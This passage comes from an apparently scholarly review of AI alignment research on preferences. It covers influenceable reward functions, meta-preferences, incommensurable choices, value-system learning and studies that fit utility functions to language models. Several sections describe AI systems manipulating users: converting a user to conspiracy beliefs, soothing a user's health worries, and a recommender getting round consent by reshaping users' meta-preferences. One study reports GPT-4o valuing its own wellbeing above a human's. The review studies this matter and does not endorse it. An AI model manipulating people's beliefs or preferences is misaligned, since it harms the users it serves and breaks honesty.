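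Participants gave the answers used for testing after they had talked to the system, a problem that newer models would not fix. Several had changed their idea of respect because of the system's suggestions. The dialogue may have drawn out what they already thought, or it may have persuaded them of something that the reward model then predicted, and either could explain the higher accuracy.

### When the AI can change the answer

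Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a woman who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may find that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. She would then eat badly and feel fine about it. An assistant could soothe the smoker's worries in the same way, and she would no longer wish to be rid of her craving.

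To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ (theta) to the usual model of situations, actions and rewards. It stands for everything in a person's state of mind that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her beliefs and moods. If action a leads from situation s to situation s′, the reward is

R_θ(s, a, s′).

The AI's action can change the person's state of mind, θ, as well as the situation, so she can value the same event differently before and after the AI has influenced her. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every state of mind she could reach.

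Their main example is Bob. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob values being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, while Bob the believer values it at 100. If doing nothing is worth 0 and there are four steps, the totals are:

| Who judges | Show them every time | Never show them | Best policy |
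|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −400 | 0 | Never |
| Bob the believer | 400 | 0 | Always |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 300 = 200 | 0 | Always |

To settle what the AI should do, someone has to decide whose judgement counts. More data about Bob would not settle it, because the model already includes everything both versions of him want.

Existing methods make that decision implicitly. As Carroll and colleagues interpret them, recommender systems that add up clicks use Bob's judgement at each step. Training a chatbot on people's verdicts about finished answers is closer to using his judgement at the end. That judgement would favour converting him even if there were only one step.

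Collecting a person's preferences before training an AI on them gives authority to his initial judgement. That protects natural Bob. But if Bob was already a believer when the AI learned his preferences, this method would have the AI keep him one, and pull him back if he began to doubt. Deferring to someone's initial judgement can also make him miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to dislike every day of that life. An AI that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

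Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. One uses the judgements Bob would have made if the AI had left him alone, but this leaves out helping him to improve. Another covers only the next step, but a system using it may still choose clickbait, which pleases people now and makes them trust it less later. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every possible Bob rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Natural Bob objects to every conspiracy theory, so the AI must do nothing.

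The rewards don't establish that the AI should side with natural Bob, even though this seems obvious. Suppose the AI nags him to practise the piano instead of showing him conspiracy theories. He hates it at first, but once he can play, he is glad of every reminder. The rewards could be the same as before, yet many people would now side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right choice may depend on facts that the model leaves out.

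### Manipulation and consent

Bob's own view of how he wants to change might supply some of those missing facts. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that nobody can separate welcome influence from manipulation without knowing how users want their own preferences to change. They mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A recipe app that gradually taught him to enjoy them would cause a change he welcomes. Earlier proposals would prevent this, because they penalised a recommender for moving users' tastes away from where they would otherwise have gone.

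Ashton and Franklin distinguish several kinds of meta-preference that such an app would need to know about. Someone can enjoy a film and wish she didn't, which they call a guilty pleasure, without wanting to lose the taste in future. People also care about what causes their preferences to change. The smoker might be glad to lose her craving through a course she chose, but furious to discover that an app had secretly trained it out of her.

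Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender tell users how a recommendation is likely to change them and ask permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. This assumes the recommender can predict the change. They also admit that it could evade this safeguard by changing users' meta-preferences first. A platform might persuade people that spending all evening on it was a sign of an open mind, and they would then consent to any later changes in their preferences.

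Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use meta-preferences as limits on what an AI may do while it tries to improve someone's wellbeing. They propose five:

- **Inner coherence:** The AI keeps the total conflict between her short-term wants, goals, commitments and values, added up over time, below a set limit.
- **Reflective endorsement:** At the end, her dissatisfaction with what happened is below a set limit.
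- **Bounded influence:** Her preferences stay within a set distance of where they would have been under some baseline, both at each moment and in total.
- **Epistemic integrity:** The AI does not increase the expected factual error in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** The less sure the AI is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

Bob's case shows why one limit would not be enough. Converting him passes the test of reflective endorsement, since he is delighted to have been converted, but it fails the test of epistemic integrity because he now believes things that are false. The piano lessons would pass both tests.

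The limit on influence is harder to apply to the smoker. Suppose the strength of her craving would stay at 8 out of 10 without help, and a treatment she has asked for lowers it by 1 a day for five days. The daily gaps from the baseline are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. If the limit were 10, the AI would have to refuse a change she wants. Kanwal and Tran recognise that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction. They leave open how to measure the gaps, where to set the limits and which baseline to use, and they have not tested the proposal on anyone.

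Their five rules are also meta-preferences in Frankfurt's sense only if the person holds them. Some people would rather be consistent, while others are happy to be torn between their work and their music. If developers choose the rules for everyone, the AI follows the developers' view of how people should change.

### Why should the higher-order wish win?

All these methods give some authority to what people want on reflection. Gary Watson questioned this in *Free Agency* (1975), pointing out that a second-order desire is just another desire. If the smoker's craving counts as truly hers only when she wants to have it, then that second-order desire seems to need a third-order desire behind it, and so on. Frankfurt answered that someone can identify with a desire so decisively that questions about higher orders no longer arise. This may well describe how people stop deliberating, but it doesn't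 show that they stop in the right place. Armstrong stops the regress for a computer by limiting the number of orders, which is just as arbitrary.

People can also absorb second-order wishes from others. Silva-Leander warns that prejudice, fear or resignation to an unjust fate may shape people's ordinary preferences, and treats their reasoned view of those preferences as a better source of value. But the same upbringing can shape that view too. A woman may want to run her department and wish she did not, because everyone around her has always said that ambition is unbecoming in women. An assistant that gave priority to her higher-order wish would help her stifle the ambition. Like Emily, the unhappy chemist, she may have better reason to act on what she wants than on what she thinks she should want.

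Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are at least more stable than preferences. A burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. They add that a serious illness, for example, can change that wish too. Stability isn't always a good sign, since a prejudice learned in childhood can last a lifetime.

How someone asks about preferences can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite classic experiments in which more people favoured a medical treatment when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, although the numbers were equivalent. Meta-preferences may be even easier to sway, because people have probably thought less about them than about surgery. Armstrong's solution is to use only data that the AI could not have influenced, such as what the person did last year. But most people say little in a year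 about what they wish they wanted, and other algorithms may already have influenced what they did say.

A person's wishes about her own preferences can conflict even when they are sincere and stable. Suppose the smoker wants to be free of her craving but also wants no machine to change her desires, and the only treatment that works for her is an app that would change them. She may have no further preference about which wish should take priority. If so, an AI that follows either wish is making that choice for her.

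### What reflection is worth

An assistant could respond to such a conflict by helping her think before it acts. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that, under broad conditions, someone who pauses to refine her values can expect to be better off for it. The paper uses the theory of Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which people rank propositions. To refine her values, a person divides an option A into more specific versions, A ∧ B₁ and A ∧ B₂, and works out what each is worth.

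Suppose the smoker values a break outside at 6 and staying at her desk at 5. She has always thought of a break as one thing, but it could be a cigarette on her own or a walk with colleagues. She expects that reflection would show one of these to be worth 8 and the other 4, but she has no idea which. If she goes out without reflecting, she is equally likely to do either, so the expected value is 6. If she reflects first, she can choose the one worth 8.

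The theorem depends on two main assumptions. One is that her present valuation of an option equals the valuation she expects to have after reflection:

U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂],

where u₁ and u₂ are the values that reflection will give the two versions, and q is the probability of the first version given that she takes option A. Here that is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. London and Mohseni call this the refinement reflection principle. The other assumption is that she thinks the two versions might differ in value. If she were certain that they were equally good, dividing the option would gain her nothing.

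Refining can also resolve conflicts between people. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange. At first they see a choice between sharing it and fighting over it, where one's gain is the other's loss. When they think about why they want it, the arborist realizes she mostly wants the seeds and the baker realizes he wants the rind, so each can have nearly everything that matters to them.

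This gives an assistant a reason to ask questions before acting on what its user seems to want. It also suggests when to stop, which helps with the regress. London and Mohseni's formula for the gain subtracts nothing for reflecting, but in practice reflection takes time. In the example, reflection is worth 2 to the smoker, so if the time it takes is worth more than that to her, she should just go outside.

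The theorem covers a narrower kind of change than the one that happened to Bob. London and Mohseni model people who spell out commitments they already have, and they exclude experiences that transform what someone cares about. They also assume that once the smoker has worked out which option is best, she will take it, but she may not when she has a craving. And the reflection principle fails if she expects someone to steer her thinking. If she expects an assistant's questions to make cigarettes seem better to her than they do now, her present valuation no longer matches the one she expects to have afterwards, so the theorem gives her no reason to let it ask them.

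## Should AI learn something richer than preferences?

The methods so far try to find the right preferences, by allowing for a person's lapses, adding her norms or asking what she wants to want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target. An AI can use them as evidence of what people value, but satisfying them should not be its goal. They attack four assumptions, which they call preferentist:

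- People act, at least roughly, to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. AI systems should meet the same standard.
- An AI is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as fully as possible.
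- An AI is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences as fully as possible.

Someone can reject the first assumption but keep the third by aiming the AI at the preferences people would have if they made no mistakes. To refute the third assumption, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore need more than evidence that people are irrational.

### Rankings without reasons

Critics of learning only preferences mainly object that a preference leaves out the reasons for it. Philosophers distinguish thin evaluative concepts, such as "better", which only rank things, from thick ones, such as honesty or health, which also describe them. Preference is a thin concept. Suppose a woman looking for a care home for her father prefers Elm House to Oak House because the staff at Elm House are kind. Her preference doesn't include that reason, so if the kind staff leave, an assistant that has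 learned only her ranking will still recommend Elm House.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling such decisions in three stages. The woman first evaluates each home separately for kindness, distance and cost. She then commensurates these values, weighing them against one another to rank the homes, though she may leave some pairs unranked. Finally, she decides what to do. Her preferences appear only at the second stage, so a learner that starts from them misses the process that will produce her next ranking.

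The first stage is hard to learn from behaviour. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, a learner has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it. Language models learn from text how people use words like "helpful", so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using them to get rough meanings for such concepts, then building those meanings into a more structured model of human decisions.

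They also suggest that a learner could tell values from mistakes by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower. The learner would then expect certain errors, such as falling back on habit when planning takes too long, and give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this might avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of different explanations fitting the same behaviour equally well, but it would do so by adding a normative assumption.

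Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score works well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. They also recognise that utility functions are useful because they are compact. A list of every comparison a person would make would be enormous and offer little guidance on choices it left out.

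### When neither option is better

The strongest formal objection to a single ordering concerns completeness. A graduate has two job offers, one as a nurse and one as a journalist. She knows what both would be like, and after long thought neither seems better. A complete preference ordering has to rank them as equal.

The small-improvement test checks whether two options are equal for someone who is torn between them. Suppose a woman is torn between a nursing job and a journalism job, and the hospital raises its offer by £500 a year. She prefers nursing with the extra £500 to nursing without it. If the two jobs had been exactly equal for her, transitivity would imply that she now prefers nursing to journalism, but she is as torn as before. The jobs were therefore not equal, and neither was better, so her preferences are incomplete. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. No utility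 function can represent her preferences, because unequal utilities for the original jobs would mean she preferred one of them, and equal utilities would mean the raise made her prefer nursing.

A defender of completeness can reply that one job is better for her and she can't tell which. Her ranking would then be complete, and she would hesitate because she is uncertain what it is. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, notes that a minority of philosophers hold this view, and rejects it without arguing against it. Wang's example comes from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang thinks the student would still have found the choice hard even if he could have predicted exactly what each option would achieve. That is plausible, but it relies on the intuition that the defender questions. The test is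 therefore more convincing evidence against the jobs being equally good than against her being uncertain which is better.

The money pump is another defence of completeness. Suppose the graduate holds the nursing offer with the extra £500. She is willing to swap it for journalism, since she doesn't prefer either, and then to swap journalism for nursing at the original salary. She ends up £500 a year worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply with the philosopher Elliott Thornley's rule that she should never accept an option worse than one she has already turned down. She can still make the first swap but must then refuse the second. This protects her without forcing her to rank the jobs, although she has to remember what she has turned down.

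### Why an optimiser misses a hard choice

Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot recognise incommensurable options. One common way for an agent to handle several objectives is to combine them into a single score, as a self-driving car does when it adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort and progress. The agent will then always find that one option scores higher or that the two tie, and neither result describes the graduate's situation.

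The other method is Pareto optimisation, which discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Wang describes a liver transplant study that simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated organs. Sharing organs over longer distances gave sicker patients more equal access but increased transport times. The researchers discarded policies by this rule and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

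That list doesn't show which choices are hard either. If a car can save a pedestrian's life or arrive one second sooner, both options stay on the list because each is better on one objective, but nobody would find the choice hard. The list can also include two options that a person considers exactly equal.

Human choices don't provide the missing information. Someone who picks a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may prefer it, may have picked arbitrarily between incommensurable options, or may have formed a preference while thinking it over. Noisy rationality makes the first two especially hard to separate. If the graduate's two offers start with the same score and the £500 raises one by 0.05, the model with β = 1 predicts that she will choose the improved offer 51% of the time. A learner would need thousands of choices to distinguish this from no effect.

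A chatbot can say that a choice is hard. Wang regards this as predicting what a decision-maker would say, since the chatbot isn't weighing objectives of its own. Wang also doubts that training data could teach it to label such choices reliably, because few people distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. But an assistant could ask the graduate whether an extra £500 would settle the choice, and she could answer without knowing those terms. Her answer would help to rule out indifference, though not uncertainty.

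An AI that recognises a hard choice still needs a way to resolve it. Wang argues that people can do this by reconsidering their priorities, and that Sartre's student would have changed who he was by doing so. No current AI can revise its own objectives in this way, and Wang is unsure whether anyone should build one that can. A personal assistant could often leave the decision to its user, but a self-driving car must act too quickly for that.

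### Why satisfy a preference at all?

Even a complete ordering may be a poor guide to what an AI should do. Besides the self-harming and adaptive preferences discussed at the start, Gabriel points to preferences about how other people live. A man may want the couple next door to separate because he disapproves of their relationship, or he may enjoy watching a rival fail. He could be fully informed, consistent and happy to have these preferences, so correcting mistakes would not remove them. An assistant that counted them like any other preference would help him restrict his neighbours' freedom.

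Gabriel considers aligning AI with people's interests instead, such as health, security and relationships. He expects people to disagree less about these than about what it is rational to want, but stealing can be in someone's interest and still be wrong. He concludes that an AI should follow moral principles, and that people with different moral beliefs need a fair way to choose those principles.

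Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find such principles hard to put into practice, and propose standards suited to an AI's social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. Such an assistant doesn't pretend to know everything its user values. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options without steering her towards one. It lets her values change but doesn't manipulate her, and it refuses to harm other people for her.

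They argue that chatbot training already works somewhat like this. Developers often ask raters which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which one they would enjoy more. A rater who would enjoy reading instructions for making fireworks can still mark them as unsafe. Her rating is a judgement about what makes a good answer, though developers usually call it her preference.

The people affected would have to agree on these standards. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that could reproduce copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, which a simple count of preferences would not give them.

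Wang objects that standards for a role can also lead to incommensurable options. If a user asks what is wrong with her novel, a more honest answer may be less kind, and perhaps neither answer is better overall. Hard choices therefore remain when standards replace preferences, but a standard can include an instruction for handling them, such as asking the user how blunt she wants the answer to be.

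### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the argument to the companies, markets and governments that shape AI. In their example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for a recommender system, then a count of daily users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue for the market, with more of what the user wanted lost at each step.

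They criticise attempts to fix preference-based approaches without replacing preferences. Some economists exclude choices made under distorting conditions such as addiction, which would let an analyst disregard the smoker's purchases. But deciding which conditions are distorting requires another normative assumption.

Writing values down in plain language doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a chatbot is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help him pass, refusing would help him learn, and explaining the ideas might do some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which response is right, and the chatbot may interpret it differently next time.

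Edelman and colleagues therefore call for thick models of value, which represent values together with the reasons for them and the relations between them. They want these models to distinguish values from cravings and fads, to represent norms that people share, and to apply to new situations. They don't specify which values are correct, but they suggest several restrictions on what can count as one:

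- **Content:** A value must be part of living well and not just a means to something else. Acquiring wealth would not count.
- **Practice:** A norm must come from something a community does and accepts, or a value from dealing with real moral situations.
- **Usefulness:** A value must hold up across many people and circumstances, as honesty tends to.
- **Improvement:** A new value must correct or extend an older one. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as parts of respect, which would help her decide when each should come first.

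Edelman and colleagues' main working example is the values cards and moral graph from the earlier survey of 500 Americans. They describe the field as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They give good reasons to want models of something richer than preferences, but do not show that an assistant using such a model would serve people better than an assistant that learned preferences well.

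### Learning what a value means and how much it counts

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more concrete method. It learns separately what each value means in a particular setting and how much weight a person gives it. In their running example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city and a slightly slower highway. The values are efficiency, measured by travel time, and sustainability, measured by fuel use. Both are costs, so scores closer to zero are better:

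| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 |

This driver takes the highway even though saving time matters more to her than saving fuel, because it saves a lot of fuel and takes only a little longer.

The method starts with a predefined list of relevant values. In the first stage, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call value grounding, experts compare routes on one value at a time. A neural network learns a reward function for each value from these comparisons. It uses observable features, such as average travel time and fuel use, to assign a reward to each stretch of road, and a route's score for that value is the sum of these rewards.

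The second stage is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. With the scores for each value fixed, the learner searches for weights that would make a driver's observed routes the best ones. A single choice narrows the possible weights only slightly. If sustainability has a weight of 1, a driver who takes the highway could give efficiency any weight up to about 2.67, where the two routes tie.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use two simulated test domains. In a firefighting scenario, it is especially hard to learn what the values mean. In Roadworld, which has a road network inspired by Shanghai's, the meanings are easier to learn, but the values are correlated, which makes their weights harder to infer. If the fastest route usually also burns the least fuel, drivers who weight speed and fuel very differently will often take the same route.

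Simulated drivers can follow the assumed weights exactly, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave testing how well the model represents real people's decisions to future work. The method also assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption can fail, since some people understand fairness as balanced give and take and others as an equal division of work.

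The weights can also mislead anyone who reads them as the driver's priorities, because "efficiency counts double" has no meaning unless the units are specified. If the learner measured time in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double to −3.6 and −4.2. With the same weights of 2 and 1, the city would then win, with −9.2 against −9.6.

### Are weighted values still a single ordering?

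Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define a person's value system as a complete and transitive ranking of the options. Weights combine several scores for each option into one total, which determines the ranking.

Fixed weights can't even represent every ordering. Suppose a fast route scores 0 for efficiency and −10 for sustainability, a green route scores the reverse, and a compromise scores −6 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise totals −6, while either the fast route or the green one totals at least −5. A driver who prefers balance could consistently rank the compromise first, but no set of weights would reproduce her ranking.

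Separating the values is still useful. The driver can see why the assistant recommended the highway and object to a particular weight. If she buys an electric car, the developers can update the sustainability scores and keep her weights, as long as the scale stays the same. With a single learned score for each route, they couldn't tell which part to change.

Wang suggests a way to use weights without forcing them into one ordering. An agent would contain several reward models with slightly different weights, each representing a permissible way to balance the objectives. It would prefer an option only if all the models agreed. Suppose one model gives efficiency a weight of 2, another gives it 3, and both give sustainability a weight of 1:

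| Weight on efficiency | City | Highway | Highway, slightly less fuel (−1.15) | Highway, much less fuel (−1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5.6 | −5.4 | −5.35 | −5.2 |
| 3 | −7.4 | −7.5 | −7.45 | −7.3 |

The first model ranks the highway higher and the second ranks the city higher, so the agent classifies the choice as hard. The rankings still differ after a small saving in fuel, just as the graduate was still undecided after the £500. With the larger saving, both models rank the highway higher.

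This proposal limits Wang's claim about optimisers, because each model here is an ordinary optimiser and the agent recognises a hard choice by comparing the models' results. Wang has not tested the idea, and someone would have to decide which weights are permissible, which behaviour alone might not settle. A driver who takes the city route on some days and the highway on others could have no fixed weights, or could have fixed weights close to 2.67 and choose noisily.

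### The case for staying with preferences

Preferences are easier to measure than the concepts that might replace them. A learner can record which route a driver took, but learning what "sustainability" means requires experts, a list of values and a shared understanding of the word. Wang defends preference data partly because it is abundant and partly because the alternatives tend to rely more on experts, which makes them less democratic.

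Richer models also give designers more discretion, because a model that separates values from cravings and slogans can be used to overrule what people say they want. A woman who grew up poor might say that becoming wealthy is what matters most to her. If the designers excluded wealth as a mere means, she would have to say what she wants the money for, because they had decided in advance that wealth couldn't be the final answer. They might be right about most people but wrong about her.

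Edelman and colleagues reply that preference methods already involve such judgements. Nobody can ask a person about every possible pair of options, so researchers need some idea of what matters before they choose their questions. The earlier results on normative assumptions support this reply. But researchers have more discretion when they also decide which answers count as values, because they can then discard answers as well as bias them through the choice of questions.

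The last defence of preference orderings is that an AI must eventually act. A self-driving car must choose a lane, however well it represents the values on each side. If its choices from every possible set of options are consistent, they will fit a complete and transitive ordering, whatever produced them. A defender can therefore accept that people have reasons, roles and plural values, and still treat an ordering as the form in which these guide action.

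Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could accept much of this, since their three-stage model produces rankings wherever people can weigh their values. The remaining disagreement is about cases where people can't. An assistant with a complete ordering would pick one of the graduate's job offers and could begin steering her towards it, while an assistant that represented the gap in her preferences could tell her that it had no basis for a recommendation. If she had to answer by noon and couldn't be reached, though, either assistant would have to accept one of the offers or let both lapse.

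## Do AI systems have a single preference ordering of their own?

Researchers also study AI systems' choices to find out what the systems themselves value. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They concluded that the more capable a model was, the more closely a single utility function fitted its choices, and that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

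### Fitting a utility function to a chatbot

The 500 outcomes, each described briefly, included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid hitting the Earth. The researchers gave the model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair several times in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each option. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a program chose which ones to ask about, favouring outcomes that looked close in value and that it had rarely compared.

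They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the kayak has a mean of 1, a horse has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks the kayak 84% of the time. With variances of 2, it does so only 69% of the time. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this one allows some outcomes to be noisier than others.

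Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. As scores rose, the fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately, and several other signs of consistency became stronger:

- Cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, fell below 1% of the trios tested in the largest models. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would produce them 25% of the time.
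- The utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results. This also held when the model had to work out the odds itself, as with a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election.
- Models increasingly valued situations for what they were likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.
- In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

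In the last result, the ordering failed to predict up to 40% of answers. But the findings together are hard to explain if a model answers each question separately and at random.

The most widely discussed result concerned human lives. The researchers fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives, and then worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

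These rates are sensitive to small differences in utility. Suppose a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. An error of 0.5 in that gap would change the rate to about 6 or 16. The curves fitted the utilities closely, but the size of the gap is estimated from how often the model reverses its answer, so it depends on the assumed form of the noise.

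### What the question format can hide

Asking a model to choose between two options in both orders, then averaging the answers, keeps a habit of picking the first option from looking like a preference, but it hides how much order matters. Suppose a model always picks x when x comes first and picks it 40% of the time when y comes first. The average is 70%, which looks like a moderate preference for x. In a real conversation, where the options appear in only one order, the model would pick y 60% of the time if y came first.

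A forced choice also cannot record that a model has no preference. The graduate torn between nursing and journalism would still answer "A" or "B" if those were the only answers allowed. Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences, but they noted that decisive answers could still be arranged at random, so they also looked for cycles. A near-even split could mean indifference, incommensurability or noise. A small-improvement test, like the extra £500 for the nurse, could help to tell these apart.

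The ordering could also be a summary of common opinion. Larger models had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learned from overlapping text. Almost any large collection of human writing would teach a model to rank $500,000 above $10. The researchers argue that the values are too structured to be merely parroted opinions, but widely shared opinions can be consistent too.

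### Can noise explain the inconsistencies?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a language model's inconsistent choices come from several orderings, each internally consistent. They tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters are public, on four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to pick the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. Each model saw every pair in four wordings and both orders.

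Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two figures:

p(A over C) ≥ max(p(A over B), p(B over C)).

Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one ordering and the same kind of independent noise affects every item, A ranks further above C than B does, so the model should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If it picks A over C only 60% of the time, its majority choices still don't form a cycle, but the rate is 20 percentage points below that minimum.

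Chance alone produces some shortfalls in any finite set of answers. To allow for this, Chawla and colleagues calculated each item's average win rate and fitted a rule under which a larger gap in win rates never makes a win less likely. They simulated 1,000 data sets from this rule and compared the average shortfall across them with the observed one. In nearly every combination of model and task, the observed shortfall was too large for chance to explain.

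Differences in wording and order did not explain the result. When the researchers tested each of the eight combinations of wording and order separately, every result was still statistically significant at the 5% level. The typical excess over chance varied widely, though. It was between 2.6 and 9.2 percentage points on the car dilemmas, depending on the model, but only 0.02 points when Qwen 3.6 35B compared cities.

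Chawla and colleagues go too far in presenting this as evidence against every model with a single ordering and noise, including Mazeika and colleagues' model. Such a model is guaranteed to meet the condition only if its items are equally noisy. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1.5, 1 and 0, and variances of 8.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The Thurstonian formula then gives a 57% chance of choosing A over B, 84% for B over C and only 69% for A over C. These choices violate the condition even though they come from a single ordering.

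Unequal noise cannot explain a cycle in which most answers favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report that GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Fifty items form 19,600 trios, so one example could include a near-tie that went the wrong way by chance. Many such cycles would count against Mazeika and colleagues' model as well.

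### A mixture of orderings

People who each have a consistent ranking can produce a cycle when they vote, as in the earlier example of three groups judging which values are wiser. Chawla and colleagues suggest that something similar happens inside a language model, since it learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values. Their mixture model first selects one of several components, each with its own scores, and then compares the two items using those scores. Within component k, the probability of picking i over j is

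α/2 + (1 − α) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j))),

where θ_i and θ_j are the items' scores in that component and α is the probability of tossing a coin instead of using them. The coin toss allows for models that decline to judge a dilemma and say they are picking at random.

To count the components, the researchers use a measure that gives less weight to minor ones. Two equal components count as 2, while components with weights of 59%, 26% and 15% count as about 2.6. The counts were:

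| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

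An asterisk marks a fit in which the estimation did not converge properly. The highest counts are also doubtful, because the model allowed at most five components. In trials on artificial data, it recovered up to four components well but did worse with five.

Human answers to the car dilemmas gave a count of 2.57 components. The main one, with a weight of 59%, spared children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, spared doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembled the main human one. The human components may simply be groups who disagree, because the answers came from many people, whereas each model's components come from a single model.

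A component doesn't necessarily reflect a value. Cities have only one correct order by size, yet four of the seven models had at least two components on that task. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two components and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They also suggest that models which knew little about half-lives may have settled on one uninformative ranking, so a single component isn't always a sign of knowledge.

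The same confusion could affect the moral dilemmas. If a model gives inconsistent answers about executives, its choices alone don't show whether this is because it has absorbed two moral views or because it handles the word "executive" unreliably.

The mixture did at least help with prediction. The researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the models to the rest, and compared their predictions for the held-out pairs. In most cases the mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry ordering, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. This makes overfitting an unlikely explanation. But the researchers acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several components, and that no independent evidence shows the components are real.

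Gemma 4 31B's answers to the car dilemmas are hard to explain on their account. Fitting the mixture model to them gave one component, but the earlier test rejected a single ordering with independent noise. At least some of the inconsistency must therefore have another source, such as some items being noisier than others.

### Do moral rankings survive a change of order?

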